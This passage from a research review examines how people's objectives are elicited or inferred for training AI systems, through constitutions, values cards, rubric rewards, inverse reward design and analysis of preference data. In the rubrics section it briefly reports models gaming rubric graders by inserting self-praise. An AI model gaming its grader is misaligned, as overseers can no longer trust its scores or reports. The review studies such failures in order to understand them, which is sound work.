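4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source.

The scoring in the last step differs between the sources. For principles based on raters' reasons, a language model uses each principle to predict the raters' choices, and

score = correct predictions ÷ (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

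The 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to nine comparisons and right in all of them scores 0.5, while one that is right in 700 of 1,000 scores 0.69. So a principle about a rare but serious danger will tend to score lower than one about clear writing. The PRISM principles have no choices to predict, so the method favours those whose group members are most alike, using similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

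The two sources emphasise different things. Bell and colleagues counted how often words related to six themes appeared in each.

| Theme | Raters' reasons for choices | General statements |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Bell and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people don't mention a principle when the model already follows it. If neither answer is dangerous, safety can't be the reason for choosing one of them. Asking raters for reasons therefore misses the same principles as recording their choices does, so a developer has to ask about safety separately. The counts are rough because they depend on a list of keywords and the two groups did different tasks, but a fourfold difference in mentions of safety is hard to explain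 by wording alone.

### What people thought of the constitution

Fifty-one people compared a ten-principle constitution from this method with one inferred from choices alone. Forty-one preferred the method's constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favoured it, two favoured the other and six rated them equal. People who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the method's constitution, while many of those who preferred the other wanted more direct answers.

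Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time, without knowing which belonged together. The new constitution's advantage disappeared, and its principles scored slightly lower on every measure, though most of the differences could be due to chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that readers notice that a constitution has no principle about harm only when they see the whole list.

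The comparison also changed two things at once, because the new constitution drew on both raters' reasons and general statements. The popular principles about ethics and safety probably came mostly from the general statements, so the survey is good evidence for asking people about their general values, but weak evidence that explanations of individual choices improved the constitution.

Bell and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). They differed much more on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers judged that the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other.

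### Asking what people pay attention to

Two people who both endorse a principle such as "respect autonomy" may interpret it differently and want different answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to elicit something more specific by asking people what they pay attention to when they make a choice well.

In their trial, a representative sample of 500 people in the United States each chose one of three difficult questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. GPT-4 interviewed each person about how the chatbot should respond. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a "values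 card", a short list of things to look for, which the person could edit. A card on honesty might list doubts about one's own claims and ways one's words could mislead. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

The next step arranges the cards in a network called a moral graph. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from relying on one value to relying on another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, then finds the winning values by passing votes along the arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, the votes for A also help C.

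The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value's final position in the graph was fair. Women who had considered an abortion expressed "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. It rose towards the top as more people voted, although nobody had designated these women as experts. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

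These votes may reflect GPT-4's writing as much as the participants' own judgment, because the researchers had the model write each story so that the change looked like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a convincing story could sway people. Showing some participants a story with the same two values in the opposite order would test how much the stories influence their votes.

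The interview question could be useful well beyond moral dilemmas. If asked what they look for, a traveller who says they value flexibility might mention whether the client has confirmed the date and what it costs to move a flight by a day, both of which an assistant can check. But the full method would probably discard these answers, since it keeps only criteria that people value for their own sake. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, for example, the method counts an intimate atmosphere as a value but not being open that evening. It would also leave out refundability if the traveller wanted it only to save money.

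Klingefjord and colleagues leave training to future work. They suggest finding the best card for each point in a conversation and having people or a language model rate answers against it.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics have become a common source of reward for tasks where no program can check the answer. A language model, called the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the positive weights)

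Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights. Suppose a flight assistant's rubric gives 5 points for staying within budget, 3 for arriving before the meeting and −4 for inventing a flight. A real, affordable flight that arrives late earns 5 of the 8 possible points, or 0.63. The score is the same whether or not the ticket is refundable, because the rubric doesn't mention refunds.

Systems also learn to exploit what a rubric leaves out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites answers that include self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which leads the grader to judge them relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such gaming as overfitting to a brittle rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this by combining 20 to 30 separate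 criteria into two to five broader ones.

Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria during training. They start with rubrics that people wrote for each prompt. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The current model answers the prompt several times, and so does an earlier version of it.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
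3. It writes these differences as new criteria with weights, then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the model learns from the result.

For example, a rubric for grading answers about how to test whether a reaction produces carbon dioxide might reward only a mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that mentions this but adds an irrelevant fact about acids would get full marks. Comparing it with an answer that leaves out the irrelevant fact shows the problem, and the new criteria can penalise irrelevant additions.

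They support the idea with a simple bound. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training step ≤ S × (total size of the missing weights)

where S depends on the model in training and not on the rubric. Adding a criterion that was really missing lowers this limit. The bound doesn't cover criteria that the person never held, and adding those could push training further from what the person wants.

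Despite the word "elicitation" in the paper's title, o3-mini writes the new criteria instead of getting them from people. Most people would probably endorse these criteria, which often concern evidence, practicality or over-long lists. But o3-mini can only guess what a particular person left out.

### Whether elicited criteria improve the trained system

Rezaei and colleagues also ran one of the closest tests of whether asking people helps. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the same prompts with different rubrics. The table gives scores on new human-written rubrics, for everyday prompts and for science and mathematics. It also gives win rates, with and without a correction for length, on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers.

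| Training reward | Everyday rubrics | Science and mathematics rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Rubrics written by people | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria added in training | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Human rubrics did better than machine-written ones on seven of nine measures, so people's criteria improved the trained system. But the new rubrics in the first two columns came from the same kinds of writers as the training rubrics, which gave the human version an advantage. On AlpacaEval, the benefit of human rubrics disappeared after correcting for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. Adding criteria from o3-mini further improved results on the two rubric tests, by roughly as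 much as switching from machine-written to human rubrics did.

Newer language models write better rubrics than o3-mini did, but their rubrics still differ from experts'. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) describe a method that drafts several rubrics, fills gaps and removes misleading criteria. Its rubrics ranked answers more like experts' rubrics than those from other automatic methods did, but the average correlation was only 0.428. When they trained a model on machine-written medical rubrics, its score on physicians' criteria rose by 20.5%. They didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much asking the physicians would have helped. *RubricHub* (2026) also reports large gains from training on about 110,000 machine-written rubrics, after which a 14-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5 on a medical test.

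Other experiments show that experts' criteria work as a reward, but they don't show that these criteria work better than the alternatives. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on experts' criteria raised a small model's score on new prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, though the researchers used those same prompts to pick the best of ten versions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) found that gains from training on experts' criteria carried over to tests designed by other teams.

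The experiments with reasons and constitutions add some support. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that experts' reasons made a better reward model than their choices alone. Bell and colleagues' constitution led to far fewer harmful suggestions than one inferred from choices, but a developer could have written "don't encourage violence" without asking anyone. To isolate the value of asking, Bell and colleagues would have had to compare their constitution with one written from scratch by a developer or a language model.

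In nearly all of this work, the criteria came from people paid to say what a good answer contains, and an AI model or the researchers judged the result. A more direct test would be to train one system on a group's choices and another on those choices plus the group's own criteria, then have the group use both for several weeks without knowing which was which. CoVal could supply the training data, since it has rankings and criteria from the same people for 986 prompts.

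## Inferring unstated objectives without asking

A traveller leaves evidence of what they want before an assistant asks any questions. They may have written booking rules for earlier trips, accumulated air miles or rated hundreds of itineraries. Using this evidence requires no further effort from the traveller, but the assistant has to make assumptions about how the evidence came about. For example, an untouched balance of air miles could mean that the traveller is saving them or has forgotten about them.

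### Rewards written for familiar situations

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She has lawns and dirt paths in mind, and writes a reward that works well on both. Later the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

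The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in those situations)

where β sets how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

None of the situations Alice considered contained lava, so she could have written the same reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. Her reward should therefore leave the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

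Suppose a user tries out two rules on a travel site, "book the cheapest ticket" and "book the cheapest refundable ticket", and gives the assistant the first. A refund is worth either 0 or 3 to the user, with equal probability, and β is 1. The assistant can draw different conclusions depending on the site.

| Tickets on the site | Chance of the first rule if a refund is worth 0 | Chance of the first rule if a refund is worth 3 | Resulting probability that a refund is worth 0 |
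|---|---|---|---|
| All refundable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Some non-refundable, $200 cheaper | 0.88 | 0.27 | 77% |

The second row is reasonable only if the user noticed the refund terms. If the user overlooked them, the assistant has mistaken an oversight for indifference. The method requires knowing which situations the designer thought about, which a record of what was on the screen doesn't show.

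The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it consider a sample of possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. That choice depends on where the rewards' zero point is set. Suppose the assistant learned its rule on the refundable-only site and now finds a non-refundable ticket that is $200 cheaper. If it counts a refund as a bonus, the cheap ticket scores 2 for certain and the refundable one scores 0 at worst, so it books the cheap one. If it counts the lack of a refund as a loss, the cheap ticket scores −1 at worst and the refundable one scores 0, so it books the refundable one. The second way is better here because the user had refundable tickets in mind when they wrote the rule. In the robot tests, the best results also came from measuring rewards against typical behaviour in the original situations.

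Those tests used maps made of small squares. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava substantially less often than robots that followed it literally. In one version the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings, and it still tended to avoid readings unlike any the designer had seen. This partly addresses the problem of features that nobody has listed. Treating the reward as evidence worked much less well when the designer's reward relied on a program that first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a simple weighting of features that matched behaviour based on those classes, and work out how uncertain to be about that weighting.

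A program stood in for the designer, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would need to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence, which made the work easier and the results better. A traveller could do the same by writing one rule for work trips and another for holidays.

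### What an intact vase suggests

People also reveal their objectives through how they leave things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she probably took care not to break it.

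To make this precise, the robot considers everything Alice might have done before it arrived:

P(present state | reward) = Σ P(history | reward)

where the sum covers all the histories that end in the present state. The robot assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose actions that served her reward well. It looks for the reward that makes the present state most probable, and adds this to the task it was given, with a weight that sets how much the task counts.

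The air miles work the same way. Suppose the traveller has taken five flights on which they could have spent miles, but has spent none. Someone who wasn't saving miles would have had a 50% chance of spending some on each flight, and so a 1 in 32 chance of spending none on all five. If a saver never spends any, and the assistant starts with even odds, it should now be 97% sure that the traveller is saving them. After one such flight it should be 67% sure. If the traveller never had a chance to spend miles, the untouched balance is not evidence either way.

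Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in a set of small simulated rooms. The first followed only the stated task, the second penalised any change to the room's features, and the third penalised actions that made previously reachable states unreachable.

| Test | Stated task only | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Infer from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
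| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalised change broke the toy train immediately to stop it from moving. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because using up a battery is hard to distinguish from getting rid of it.

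The last row shows the method's most important failure. Alice's route went nowhere near the second vase, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from finding it intact, and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where she had started, because it then had to consider that she might have set off from the purple door and walked around the vase.

Several other things can go wrong:

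- **The robot may misjudge how long Alice has been there.** If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but two apples collected in 100 steps look like a lack of interest in apples.
- **The room may conflict with the task.** The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while most tasks require some change. Shah and colleagues simply added the two together, and suggested that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask.
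- **People don't bring about everything they want.** Everyone wants oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody put it there, so this method would not infer that preference.
- **People don't get round to everything they want.** A messy room may belong to someone who would love a tidy one but has no time to clean it.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method beyond small grids. A simulated robot's body has far too many possible histories to list, so the extended method trains one model to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before it, and uses both to simulate backwards. It then simulates forwards from that earlier point, using its current estimate of the reward. If a vase breaks in the forward simulations but is intact in the observed state, the estimate must be wrong, and the method raises the reward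 for intact vases.

From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the method could learn to reproduce the skill. The snapshot included the speed of each joint, so it contained much more information than a photograph would. Because the states came from trained programs rather than people, the result shows that the calculation can handle bigger problems but leaves open whether the state of a person's home reveals what they want.

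### One formula for many kinds of evidence

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out that methods like these have a common form. In each case, the person picks one option from a set, and tends to pick options that lead to good outcomes:

P(choice | reward) = exp(β × reward of what the choice leads to) ÷ Σ exp(β × reward of what each option leads to)

With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. To use it for a new kind of evidence, a developer has to decide what else the person could have done and what each option means for the system's behaviour.

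| Evidence | Options the person had | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | The two outputs shown | That output |
| Written reward | All the rewards the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the designer's situations |
| State of a room | All the states the room could be in | The histories that end in that state |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on |

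This formula doesn't match the earlier methods exactly. In the room example, it averages the rewards of the possible histories, whereas Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of those histories.

A shared formula makes it easy to combine evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the system multiplies their probabilities. The assistant that was 77% sure a refund was worth nothing to the user would lower that probability to 42% if the user then picked a refundable ticket over a non-refundable one that was $150 cheaper. The system can also work out which kind of evidence to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

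The main danger is that the assistant gets the set of options wrong. It might assume the traveller chose not to spend air miles on five flights when the airline had blocked their use on all five. The assistant isn't shown the real options, as it would be in a comparison, so more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Even with the formula, behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes.

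Some later research focuses on evidence that people give deliberately. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. It treats implicit evidence separately, on the grounds that a system must eventually turn it into an explicit reward signal.

### Reading objectives out of preference data

Developers of chat assistants already have a lot of evidence from preference comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons can predict choices without making clear what it has learned, so researchers have looked for ways to describe the data in words.

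In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. A language model first suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group and tests it on every pair. It then ranks the principles by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

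GPT-4o could predict most typical choices without any list, so the researchers also tested it on a dataset with every choice reversed. With a list derived from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without the list. The method also found rater preferences that developers might not want. In PRISM, raters favoured the answer with a numbered list in 72% of the pairs where that principle applied. They favoured the answer that put neutrality before information in 58% of relevant pairs, compared with 41% on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers.

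These principles fit the raters' choices, but the raters may have had other reasons, and different lists of principles can fit equally well. By default, the method also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. This removes a lot of clutter, but it would probably also remove a rule about medical emergencies.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) observe that human feedback can change language models in unpredictable ways. They distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that differ between the two answers in a pair, regardless of which one the rater picked. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the rater's choice. On the refundable-only travel site, price would be both measurable and expressed, but refundability would be neither because all the options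 share it.

The method converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then takes the difference between the two lists. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-describes that difference using about four of 32 learned features. GPT-5 looks at examples of each feature and gives it a description, and another model checks that the description fits new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how each feature affects the choice:

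P(A over B) = logistic(constant + b × difference in the feature + c × difference in length)

Across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. When Movva and colleagues compared the features with raters' written explanations, 60% of explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being explained, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

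Which preferences could be measured depended heavily on how developers had produced the answers. Participants in PRISM and in another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to talk about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those varied more in content. A developer can check how the answers vary before paying anyone to compare them, while it is still cheap to add missing kinds of variation.

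The expressed preferences often conflicted. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while raters in PRISM disliked them. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. The gain came from overruling the visitors' choices, so this is a case of a developer applying its own standard.

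A strong effect can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the raters called themselves politically centrist or left-leaning. They probably rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with what they had asked. A reward model could easily learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in answers to people who care about it.

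*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) extracted a longer list of preferences from comparisons, 4,469 in total, and sorted them into 21 categories. Even a list this long includes only preferences that the comparisons contain.

### What a reward signal encourages

The objectives in a dataset may differ from those that a system picks up in training. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present Obj-Disco, a method for describing a reward signal based on how a system changes when trained on it. The method needs the reward scores and copies of the system saved at different points in training.

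1. It finds prompts for which the objectives identified so far explain the reward badly.
2. A language model reads the system's answers to those prompts over the course of training, and suggests objectives that would account for the changes.
3. Obj-Disco picks the suggestion that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It keeps that objective only if other language models can score answers consistently from its description, and if the scores change in a predictable way during training.
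5. It repeats these steps until it has enough objectives, and fits a simple function, such as a weighted sum, that combines them into an approximation of the reward.

To check the result, the researchers trained a new copy of the system on the discovered objectives and calculated

model fit = average original reward of the new copy ÷ average original reward of the system trained on the original reward

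This was consistently above 90%, both for rewards the researchers had built themselves and for several public reward models. Asking a language model to list the objectives sometimes came close, but the results varied more.

The 90% figure is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on where the reward's zero is, which comparisons can't determine. For example, average rewards of 1 and 2 give a fit of 50%, but adding ten points to every score raises the fit to 92% without changing the system's behaviour. Two systems can also earn similar rewards while behaving differently.

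The first user study is therefore a useful check. Participants saw an answer from the original system and picked the most similar of four other answers.

| Source of the answer | Share of picks |
|---|---|
| System trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| System trained on objectives listed by a language model in one go | 27.1% |
| System with no such training | 20.6% |
| System trained on objectives from a filtering method | 16.7% |

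Obj-Disco did best, but people still picked another answer nearly two thirds of the time. In a second study, participants saw example answers and tried to identify which of four objectives they illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% with random ones, about the same as guessing. A developer who reads a handful of examples may not understand what an objective means in practice.

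In one run on a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to clear, specific advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. A description of helpfulness would be unlikely to include the last of these. Over 34 runs, an AI judge found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of Obj-Disco's lists, compared with 44.1% for a list of 15 objectives that the researchers had written in advance and 0% for the language model that listed objectives in one go. A single run of Obj-Disco thus has about a 40% chance of finding no misaligned objective. If runs are independent, three runs would find at least one about 93% of the time.

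### Comparing the result with what people want

If a developer applied all three methods to an assistant trained on the refundable-only site, the methods would correctly show that the data and the reward favour low fares. They would not show that refunds are missing, because neither the data nor the reward contains information about what the user wanted. Even a perfect description of the reward would not reveal the omission. Finding it requires comparing the description with the principal's objectives, which usually means asking the principal.

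The right response depends on what the comparison shows. If the user says they want refunds but refundability never varies in the data, the developer needs new pairs of tickets that differ in refundability. If it varies but has no effect on choices, the user may have overlooked the terms or may value refunds less than they said. If the reward favours something the user never mentioned, such as airlines with blue logos, the developer should ask the user whether they forgot to mention it or don't want it.

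Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested a version of this comparison with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model had identified ten dimensions for each subject, such as emotional depth for films. Everyone made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three statements about what the choice implied, and could confirm each statement, remove it or change its strength. The table shows how much these edits improved predictions of people's other choices.

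| What participants could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove a statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. In both subject areas, participants preferred summaries that took their edits into account. This was true even of those who confirmed or removed statements about films, although their edits did not improve accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues used different settings for the summaries and the accuracy test, which may explain some of the mismatch. Still, a person's approval of a summary is weak evidence that it is right. Participants could also correct only what was on the list. Someone who cared mainly about whether a film had subtitles could adjust the weight on emotional depth, but could not add subtitles as an eleventh dimension.
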